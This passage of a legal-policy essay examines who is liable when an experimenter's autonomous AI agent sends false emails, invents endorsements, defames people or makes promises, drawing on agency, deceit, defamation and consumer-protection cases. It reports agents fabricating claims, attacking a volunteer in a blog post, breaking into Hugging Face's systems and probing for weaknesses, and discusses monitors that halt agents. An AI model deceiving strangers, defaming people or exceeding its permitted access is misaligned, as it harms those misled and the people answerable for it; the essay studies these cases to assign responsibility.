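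Decisions under this rule are still less independent than a trial board's. The research team, which wants the results, helps decide whether an alarm is false, and the wording "expected to" allows exceptions. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Restarting a run deserves at least as much care as stopping it. In July, staff resumed testing after they had fixed the weakness the agents had used, but before they understood why the agents had been looking for one.

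OpenAI also set thresholds for intervening in training. Depending on its severity, misbehaviour calls for immediate containment, correction during training, or changes before the next run. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevent the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems that year, so it needs a halting rule for when the guardrails fail.

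Ines may get some of this protection through the model she rents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that can halt an outside developer's agent when its actions don't seem to match its instructions. Whether it can halt an agent depends on how the scaffold connects to the model, and one common type of connection isn't covered. The monitor also reacts only after the agent has acted, so an email may already have been sent. OpenAI tells developers not to retry blocked work automatically. A scaffold that starts its agent every half hour could do exactly that, so Ines should check that her off switch also turns off the schedule.

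### The case for letting a run go on

An experimenter who stops after an agent's second false message can't see what it would do after its hundredth, and such studies are often meant to find rare behaviour. The Village's agents stated an intention to fabricate something in only about one in 1,700 reasoning summaries, so a researcher would need about 5,100 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. When discussing its long-running model, OpenAI similarly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures appear only in use.

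Stopping early also distorts the figures. If Ines halts her agent because two of its first five messages were false, the observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could be 5%. Anyone who publishes a rate from a halted run should publish the stopping rule with it.

People learned a lot from the Hugging Face incident because it continued. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Nobody would have learned this if OpenAI had ended the run in June.

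Hugging Face bore much of the burden of producing that knowledge. Its staff, who had never agreed to take part in a test, worked around the clock, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and may benefit from the drug, yet a board can still stop the trial to protect them. It would be strange to give less protection to people who never agreed and have nothing to gain.

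Researchers can also usually study rare behaviour without exposing strangers to it. When an agent lies to someone or harms them, the experimenter can cut off its contact with the outside world and continue the run in a simulation, as the UK institute did when it later reran its evaluation. She may learn less, but that doesn't justify continuing a harm she already knows about. A long run among real people is easier to defend when the errors are rare and trivial, and when anyone affected can have the run paused.

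At present, affected people often can't do that. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The paper proposes that an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The model developer then searches its logs for the phrase to find the account behind the agent. Ines's headteacher needs only Ines's own address in every email, provided that Ines pauses the agent whenever a complaint arrives.

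Stopping can do harm too. If Ines switches her agent off on day nine, a school may be waiting for an answer about a trip on day ten, and an agent that runs a café has suppliers and staff who depend on it. A plan for stopping should name who will answer open messages and keep the agent's reasonable commitments. Stopping an agent also can't take back what it has already sent or posted. An OpenAI model posted results on GitHub, where people were competing to train a small model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other competitors had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited them.

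## Whether an agent's words legally bind the experimenter

Ines never wrote, read or approved the email about the twelve schools, and she can't take it back. To claim that she misinformed him, the headteacher first has to show that the law treats the statement as hers, which lawyers call attribution. Attribution alone doesn't mean she owes him anything, because the law doesn't require compensation for every false statement.

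### Three routes from the agent to Ines

The simplest way to hold the experimenter bound is to treat the agent as a tool. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal treated an automatic ticket machine's invitation to park as the company's offer, although none of its staff knew that the driver had arrived. On this view, Ines's agent is more complex than a ticket machine but has the same legal status, so its words count as hers.

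An agent's words might also bind the experimenter through authority. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's definitions, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority to do something when the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal wants it done. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

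Suppose Andon Labs had privately told Mona, the agent that runs its Stockholm café, to spend at most $500 on supplies, and Mona ordered $2,000 worth. A human manager who did this would lack actual authority but have apparent authority, because the company had put the manager in charge and provided an email address. The supplier could therefore make the company pay. An agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The AI Village's agents could tell everyone that Heifer backed them without committing Heifer to anything, because Heifer had done nothing to suggest that it backed them.

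The third route is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful.

Neither authority nor vicarious liability was designed for software. According to the Restatement's 2006 commentary, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. The commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an unanticipated malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other instrument. Twenty years later, a group of lawyers convened by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also agreed that AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense, according to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*.

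Courts could still apply the rules by analogy. Apparent authority would carry over fairly easily because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed. Actual authority would be harder to carry over because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

Vicarious liability fits worst. It makes one person liable for a wrong that another commits, but a program has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for which Ines could be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and judges, took this position in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement doesn't bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Ines could still be vicariously liable for Tomas if she employed him and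 he ran the agent carelessly.

In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a seller of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The alleged agent was the company, not its software, so the ruling does not establish that software can be a legal agent.

Some duties stay with a person even when someone or something else does the work. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The taskforce thinks someone with such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes harm, even if using the AI wasn't negligent. Ines has no duty of this kind towards the headteacher.

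### Emily Lloyd's cottages

Vicarious liability would matter most where the experimenter had been careful, because it does not require the experimenter to be at fault. When the wrongdoer is human, it can extend even to fraud committed for the wrongdoer's own benefit, as in *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), where a law firm was held liable for its clerk's fraud on a client.

Emily Lloyd, a widow, owned two cottages and wanted a better income from her property. She consulted a firm of Liverpool solicitors, where a managing clerk named Frank Sandles handled such business without supervision. Sandles had her sign two documents that he said were needed to sell the cottages, but they transferred her property to him, and he used it to raise money for himself. The firm's owner knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. The Court of Appeal held that the firm was not liable for a fraud the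 clerk had committed for his own benefit. The House of Lords reversed that decision because the firm had put Sandles in charge of this kind of business and he had cheated Lloyd while doing it.

There is a good argument for treating software the same way. Two centuries earlier, the English chief justice John Holt had explained that when someone must lose by a deceit, it is fairer for the loss to fall on the person who trusted the deceiver than on a stranger. Ines, not the headteacher, chose the agent and gave it an email account. Without such a rule, a firm could also reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software. It would have to pay for a clerk's lie however careful it had been, but perhaps for the software's lie only if it had been careless. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) develops this analogy between AI systems and human agents.

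One objection is that the House of Lords made the firm pay for a fraud by Sandles, who knew he was lying, and it is doubtful whether there can be a fraud when no human knew the statement was false. The firm could also dismiss Sandles and sue him for the money, whereas Ines can't recover anything from a program. And Lloyd trusted Sandles because he worked for a solicitors' firm, while people have much less reason to trust an unknown website.

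IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) gives arguments for and against liability without fault. Such liability would spare outsiders from complicated disputes over who was careless, but it could extend too far and encourage other people to take less care. The case for it is stronger against a company that replaces its staff with agents than against Ines. Even for a company, the tool route already attributes most of the agent's words to it. Vicarious liability would add a duty to pay for false statements that the company had taken reasonable care to prevent.

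### Jake Moffatt's air fare

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement treated the chatbot as a tool. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that bereaved customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that contradicted it.

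Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still didn't pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed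 page or a chatbot.

Rivers found that the airline had been negligent. It owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found Moffatt's reliance on the answer reasonable, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them.

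Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The fares and charges he lists give damages of $670.88, but he made two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

This decision carries limited weight. It doesn't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before the release of ChatGPT. The decision's main point is still sound. If a company can't avoid responsibility for a simple chatbot by calling it independent, it has no better excuse when it chose to let an agent improvise.

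### When the speaker isn't a business

Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt. Ines can argue that her case is importantly different because her website is free and the headteacher had never used it or asked her anything.

Despite this, the email is probably still hers. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce's approach is that a person can be responsible for a chatbot's statements if they present it as communicating on their behalf. They are probably not responsible if they only pass something on as AI output, with no knowledge of whether it is true. Ines told her agent to win users for her site and gave it an email account to do so. A headteacher would naturally take its messages as coming from the site.

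A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a provider may be less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and disclaims having reviewed it. This makes sense when someone has chosen to ask a chatbot a question, but it is less fair to a stranger who receives an unsolicited email, because an experimenter could then avoid responsibility for 300 messages by adding one sentence to each. A notice that the sender is an AI agent writing for Ines's website would also show the headteacher whose message it was.

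The lack of payment matters more for the duty of care, though it isn't decisive. In *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), a man found a used car for a friend as a favour and recommended it to her, although he had noticed signs of damage. The car was unroadworthy, and the Court of Appeal made him pay damages. His lawyer had conceded that he owed her a duty of care, however, and one judge doubted that he did. She had also asked for his advice, whereas the headteacher hadn't asked for anything, so a court might well find that Ines owed him no legal duty over an advertising claim.

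He would also need to have lost something, and signing up to a free website involves almost no loss. The school that cancelled its trip after the agent invented a lost licence would have a better claim, because it lost $600 by acting on the kind of warning that schools act on.

Attribution works differently for defamation, because liability depends on who published the words. The taskforce's test is whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a person is more likely to meet that test if they reviewed the text first, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business. The person who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, says they did neither. But they had set up the agent to blog in public without asking them first, and a court could reasonably call that authorisation.

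The review factor would be a bad reason not to read an agent's posts, because not reading them can itself be careless.

None of these rules helps a victim who can't find the experimenter. Shambaugh's attacker is still anonymous. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person.

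### California's barred defence

A California statute bars one argument Ines might make, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, denies this defence to anyone sued over harm who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence. The wording isn't limited to businesses, so it would cover a hobbyist like Ines if a school sued her in California.

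The section doesn't make anyone liable, so a school would still have to prove every element of its claim, such as carelessness and loss. It expressly preserves every other defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant show that other people were partly at fault. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remain. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

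It may be hard to tell the barred argument from the permitted ones. Ines can't say, "The agent did it by itself, so it has nothing to do with me," but she can say, "No careful person would have expected an agent to invent a headteacher." She would probably support this with the same log entries, which show that nobody told the agent to do it.

A similar problem arises when defendants argue that a later event broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggests in *AI and the Law* (2025) that defendants might argue this about an AI system's unpredicted output. If Ines argued only that the agent acted independently, she would be making the barred argument in different words. But if someone had broken into the agent's account and altered its notes, she could present that as evidence about causation.

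AB 316 therefore leaves the unforeseeability defence much as it was. English law seems to reach a similar result without a statute, since the taskforce thinks that people who develop or deploy an AI could be liable for harm it causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The IMDA group left open who should bear losses that nobody could have foreseen. The English judge Vos (2026) recounts in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed directive on AI liability.

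### Promises and contracts

The law is stricter about contracts than about careless statements. Someone who breaks a contract usually has to pay damages even if they did their best to keep it.

Suppose Ines's agent emails the headteacher that the site will pay $600 towards the coach deposit of any school that signs up by Friday, and he signs up. Courts ask what a reasonable person in his position would have understood, not what Ines intended. He could very likely hold her to the offer, since new companies do make such offers and this one came from the site's address. This is so even though the agent's card had only $200 on it. Being unable to afford the payment would be no defence.

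He would also receive more for breach of contract than for a careless false statement. Contract damages aim to put him where he would have been if Ines had kept the promise, so he would get $600. Damages for a careless false statement aim to cover only what he lost by relying on it. If he had given up a $200 discount elsewhere because of the email, he would get $200.

Moffatt's award blurred this distinction. Rivers said he was applying the second measure, and he accepted that Moffatt would not have paid the full fare for a last-minute flight. But he awarded the difference between the full fare and the reduced one, which is what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's statement had been true.

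A customer can't enforce an offer that no reasonable person would take seriously, so an experimenter risks losing money only on believable promises. In *Leonard v PepsiCo* (1999), an American court rejected a man's claim to a fighter jet that a television advertisement had jokingly offered for seven million Pepsi points. The customer who got an Andon Labs vending agent to agree to sell a Cybertruck for a dollar couldn't enforce that deal either.

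Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999 and adopted by nearly every American state, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. Ines therefore could not avoid a contract under the act just by objecting that no human agreed to it. A federal act of 2000 adds the condition that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person concerned. Both laws allow software to make a valid contract, but other rules decide whose contract it is.

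A United Nations model law from 2024, which countries can adopt, goes further. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. This would protect Ines if a headteacher tricked her agent into promising him a coach, but not if he believed a plausible offer.

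Singapore's highest court decided a similar question about ordinary software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs exchanged one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader who gained. To decide whether that trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known, which they could do because the program followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model doesn't follow fixed rules, and Ines didn't write the model, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

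Burgess, by contrast, starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. That may be right about control, since Ines couldn't guarantee what her agent would do. But commerce relies on people making promises through others.

The headteacher can't rely on Ines's own contracts. The model developer's terms of use may forbid deception, but he isn't a party to them, and outsiders generally can't enforce other people's contracts.

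### Tool, employee or animal

Some lawyers also compare AI systems to animals, which act by themselves and can't be sued. Under the traditional common-law rule, if the owner of a normally harmless animal, such as a dog, knows that it is dangerous, the owner has to pay for the harm it does, even without further proof of carelessness. The three analogies would lead to different results for Ines.

| If the agent is like | Is the claim about twelve schools her statement? | Must she have been careless to owe damages for it? | Do its promises bind her? | Her best defence |
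|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Yes | Usually | Yes | She took reasonable care |
| An employee | No, but she answers for it if it was a legal wrong | No | Yes, if it had actual or apparent authority | It was acting outside its job |
| An animal | No | No, if she knew it tended to do this | No | It had never done this before |

The employee analogy is harsh on careful experimenters, who could be liable for lies the agent tells in the course of its work. It may be too lenient when the agent does something bizarre, because employers can escape liability for wrongs that had too little to do with the job. Ines might therefore have to pay for an exaggerated email but not for an essay attacking the headteacher's character.

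The animal analogy fits words poorly because animals don't make offers. Its rule about known tendencies is more useful, but it isn't obvious what counts as the same animal when thousands of agents may run on one model. A lie by any of these agents is evidence about the others. If the model counts as the animal, one of its agents had probably lied to someone before Ines started her run.

The tool analogy has the most support in existing law, including the Restatement, the taskforce's statement and the Moffatt decision, but it can leave the victims of careful experimenters without compensation. Slaughter and May note that, unless a contract provides otherwise, whoever suffers a loss that was nobody's fault usually has to bear it. If Ines had taken every reasonable precaution, the school that cancelled its trip would probably have to bear the $600 itself.

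## Fraud and misrepresentation when no human meant to deceive

The school that cancelled its trip might still recover its $600 if it could prove fraud. The civil claim for fraud, which common-law lawyers call deceit, doesn't require a duty of care, so it wouldn't matter that Ines and the school were strangers. Fraudsters also have to pay for direct losses that nobody could have foreseen, as the English Court of Appeal held in *Doyle v Olby* (1969). But the school would have to prove something about Ines's state of mind, and she didn't know her agent had told the school that its coach company had lost its licence.

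Deceit has five elements, though courts word them differently:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact.
2. The defendant knew that it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawyers call this scienter.
3. The defendant intended the claimant to rely on it.
4. The claimant relied on it.
5. The claimant lost something as a result.

If the law treats the agent's email as Ines's statement, the school can prove the first element, and it clearly relied on the email and lost money. Ines probably also intended reliance in a general way, since she wanted schools to act on what the agent wrote. The claim fails on scienter, because Ines had never seen the sentence and the agent that composed it isn't a legal person whose guilty knowledge could make it liable.

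### Is it reckless to release an agent that invents things?

The leading case on scienter is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tram company in Plymouth could use horses but needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, to use steam. Its directors assumed consent was a formality and told investors the company had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they said. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if it is careless, though a very unreasonable belief may be evidence that the speaker didn't hold it.

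This test makes more sense if we apply it to what Ines believed about her agent's messages in general. Taken literally, it would make her a fraudster because she can't have believed a sentence she didn't know existed. It would also make an employer a fraudster whenever a clerk made an honest mistake in a letter.

If an experimenter honestly thinks that 2% of her agents' messages contain a falsehood, she genuinely believes that any given message is very probably true, even though she expects about six false ones in a run of 300. She could not honestly believe a typical message if she had read that most of the AI Village's outreach emails contained false claims, and then ran the same models with the same kind of goal and no new precautions. Going ahead anyway would look like not caring whether the messages were true. No court has set a percentage of false messages at which honest belief ends.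 How she handles the risk is also evidence of whether she cares about the truth. An honesty rule in the prompt suggests that she does, and "I don't care how" suggests that she doesn't.

An American libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), supports this distinction. Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely said he was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Public figures who sue for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion in a later case, describes how a Georgia court rejected his claim. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.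 So general knowledge that a model sometimes invents things was not enough, although the court also relied on OpenAI's warnings to users.

A school could reply that Ines was about 99.8% sure to mislead somebody, and the law often treats people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits this idea to harm to a particular person or a small group. Someone who builds a skyscraper can be nearly certain that a worker will get hurt, but doesn't intend the injury. Ines is in much the same position. She may have been negligent if she omitted precautions, but she didn't commit fraud merely because someone was almost certain to be misled.

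### Whose knowledge counts

Between them, the model developer and Ines may know enough to predict the lie, but English law doesn't let a claimant combine their knowledge to establish the dishonesty that fraud requires. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that it had serious structural problems. His estate agent, who didn't know, told the buyers that any building society would lend on it. The Court of Appeal held that neither man had committed fraud, because the agent believed what he said and the owner didn't know the agent was saying it. The owner would have committed fraud if he had kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers.

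The Singapore cryptocurrency case, *Quoine v B2C2*, dealt with software more directly, although it concerned mistakes in contracts rather than fraud. A programmer had set his company's trading program to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when other offers ran out, and the program sold ether at that extraordinarily high price. The exchange said he meant to exploit other traders' errors, but the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) found that he had not known of any such mistake.

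Much of its reasoning could apply to Ines. The court considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any time until the contract was made. Someone who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent at the start. The court asked whether the programmer knew of that type of mistake and acted to take advantage of it, so he didn't have to foresee the exact mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge.

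Ines's agent doesn't follow fixed rules as those programs did, but one can still ask whether she knew that it told this type of lie and kept it running because she benefited. The rule about shutting one's eyes also fits people who avoid reading their agents' logs. The MJ Rathbun experimenter told the agent to answer comments without asking first. A court could treat the experimenter as having known about the falsehoods if they suspected the agent was writing them and didn't want to find out, but not if they were just lazy.

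*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, the paper proposes holding the people who design, maintain or use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Otherwise, people could escape liability by using a program, which can't have guilty knowledge.

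They argue that the law sometimes protects careless speakers because fear of being sued may keep people quiet about things that matter, whereas a program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is true of the program, but Ines would pay the damages, and she can be frightened. If deceit required only a lack of reasonable care instead of scienter, she could also face fraud's harsher remedies for ordinary carelessness. An objective standard is a fair way to decide whether she should compensate the school, but a poor way to decide whether she is a fraudster, because people reasonably take that word to mean that she was dishonest.

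*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, and the answer depends on the legal rule involved. Under this approach, a court could treat the agent's falsehood as intentional for one purpose without giving the agent legal personhood or treating Ines as dishonest for every other purpose.

### After Ines reads the log

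Suppose the agent tells a school on Monday that twelve other schools already use the site. On Wednesday Ines reads the log and sees that this is false. The school is due to sign up for a new paid version on Friday. Ines was innocent on Monday, but by Friday she knows the school is about to pay her because of a lie.

In many legal systems, Ines can't just wait for the money. In the English case *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told a buyer that it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract four months later, most of the patients had gone. The Court of Appeal let the buyer cancel because the doctor should have told him. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* requires a party to a business transaction to correct an earlier statement if they learn, before the transaction is complete, that it is untrue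 or misleading. If Ines deliberately says nothing, her silence can amount to fraud.

This duty mainly protects people who are about to deal with the speaker, whereas the school that cancelled its trip was dealing with a coach company. If Ines had found the false warning before the school acted on it, she would clearly have had a moral duty to correct it, but a legal duty would be less certain. A correction on Saturday would come too late to prevent the Friday payment, although she might still have to return the money.

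Emails the agent has yet to send are a simpler case. If Ines leaves the claim about the twelve schools in the agent's notes after Wednesday, she knows that the agent will probably repeat it. A school that relies on a later email doesn't need to show that she had a special duty to correct the claim, because she had the guilty knowledge before the agent sent that email.

*Starbuck v. Google* concerns the effect of a warning on a much larger scale. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbots falsely linked him to sexual assaults, a shooting and other crimes. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the 22 statements he is suing over all date from 14 August or later. In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that Starbuck might be able to prove that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached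 the people responsible, who could have acted but did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice. There was no comparable evidence of a warning in *Walters*.

The ruling doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong, because at this stage in Delaware a claim only has to be possible, and the judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. She let him rely on a chatbot's supposed admission that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. That is weak evidence, because his case depends on the chatbot making things up. An agent's account of what its experimenter wanted deserves similar caution. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta before any court ruled on it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

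Starbuck will also have to show that the individuals responsible for the statements had the guilty knowledge, not just that someone in the company did. This can be difficult in a large organisation, where the lawyer who reads a complaint may never speak to the engineer who could act on it. A hobbyist like Ines is the person responsible, and has that knowledge after reading the complaint.

### Negligent misrepresentation

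A careless false statement can also lead to liability. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that people may owe a duty of care when others reasonably rely on their information, even without a contract. The claimant still lost, because the bank that supplied the information had disclaimed responsibility for it.

Courts keep this claim narrow because one careless email could otherwise make its sender liable to everybody who forwarded or believed it. In American law, the speaker must generally have supplied the information in the course of business or had a financial interest in the transaction, and must have intended the information to guide a limited group of people in their own business dealings. Ines, who runs a free site as a hobby, may have neither a business nor a financial interest. A company that let an agent write the same email to win paying customers would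 have a weaker defence.

English law is tougher on the speaker if the false statement leads to a contract with them. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the speaker must pay damages unless they prove that they believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to, until the contract was made. If a school bought the new version after reading about the twelve schools, Ines would find this hard to prove about a sentence she had never read. Not having read it would help her against a charge of fraud but could make her liable under this act.

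### Deceptive practices

A claim can usually violate consumer-protection law even if the speaker didn't intend to deceive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, without proving that anyone meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. A 2024 FTC rule also prohibits falsely claiming in commerce that a business endorses something, and it counts non-profit organisations as businesses. An invented endorsement from a charity is therefore close to what the rule forbids, although the FTC can obtain civil penalties only if the offender knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful.

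These laws are less certain to cover experimenters. The FTC's main statute covers individuals, but it covers organisations only if they operate for their own or their members' profit, which leaves out most genuine charities. A hobbyist is covered only if the activity is in commerce or affects it, which is arguable for a free website and clearer for one that charges. The statute doesn't let victims sue, but many state laws do, and some of those cover non-profits.

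A German appeal court applied this kind of law to a chatbot in May 2026. A user asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine practice, whether the practice's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot falsely answered that they were. When the user asked further questions, it gave the directors specialist titles that don't exist. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that it had learned only from accurate text, and that nobody could have foreseen the answers.

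The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the practice's own commercial conduct and ordered it not to repeat them. The practice showed that it had enough control over the chatbot by quickly fixing the problem with a new instruction and a word filter. The judges didn't think foreseeability mattered, but added that the practice should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and the chatbot to invent an answer. They left open what would happen if a user had provoked the falsehood with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

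This reasoning would count against Ines if she were running a business, because she too could have added an instruction not to invent users. But the German law covers conduct that promotes a business, so a person experimenting with a free hobby site could fall outside it.

### Defamation

The degree of fault a defamation victim must prove depends on the country, who the victim is and what remedy they seek. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove only negligence to recover compensation, while a public figure has to prove actual malice. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, would have a good argument that he was a private person, since he had become known mainly for rejecting some code. He would still have to show that the post contained damaging false statements of fact rather than just harsh opinions. If the experimenter left the post online after learning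 of the errors, that would also be evidence against them.

Section 230, a US statute, often shields website owners from liability for what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) argues that the statute offers no protection for content an AI generates. That makes sense, because no other person posted the false statement.

Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to people who publish a model's output themselves, but would add a duty to take reasonable steps to check it first. They would treat someone who prompts a model to produce damaging material about a public figure, true or not, as acting with actual malice. A persona file that tells an agent to push back falls well short of such a prompt.

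German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that they were at fault. In January 2026, Google's search engine suggested the German word for a scam to complete a Munich publisher's name. Its AI-written overview then described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later produced much the same text.

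In May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview went beyond the linked pages, and that Google could have compared the two. Google argued that users know they must check what an AI tells them. The judges replied that the chance to check doesn't excuse a false statement, and that an overview nobody could trust would be of little use. Warnings to users did help OpenAI win *Walters*, but that American case was about damages, while the Munich publisher wanted the claims to stop.

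Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a pattern in these rulings and two from 2025, in which courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg also accepted that companies can be liable for what their AI systems say. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". The pattern is real, but this conclusion goes a little too far while the Hamm ruling is open to appeal and Google, according to the trade magazine Security Management, plans to appeal the Munich one. The Munich rule about fault isn't limited to companies, so an experimenter could face the same kind of order, though a court might consider how much control she had over a rented model.

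### An endorsement and an invoice

Suppose Ines's agent emails a school, falsely claiming that a well-known charity recommends her site, and the headteacher deletes the email. The agent then sends another school a $90 invoice for printed trip planners that nobody ordered. That school's office assumes a teacher ordered them and pays.

| Element of deceit | Invented endorsement | Invented order |
|---|---|---|
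| False statement of fact | Yes | Yes |
| Ines knew or was reckless | Not on these facts | Not on these facts |
| Intended reliance | Yes, in a general way | Doubtful, unless she wanted the agent to send invoices |
| Reliance | No | Yes, the office paid |
| Loss | No | $90 |

The first school couldn't sue for deceit even if Ines had written the email herself, because the school didn't act on it. The charity might have a claim, since American trademark law forbids false endorsements in commerce even when nobody meant to deceive. The second school's main obstacle is Ines's state of mind. If she had seen the invoice in the log before the office paid and let it stand in the hope of getting the money, the school would have a strong claim for deceit. Even if she is innocent, the school can ask for its $90 back because it paid by mistake.

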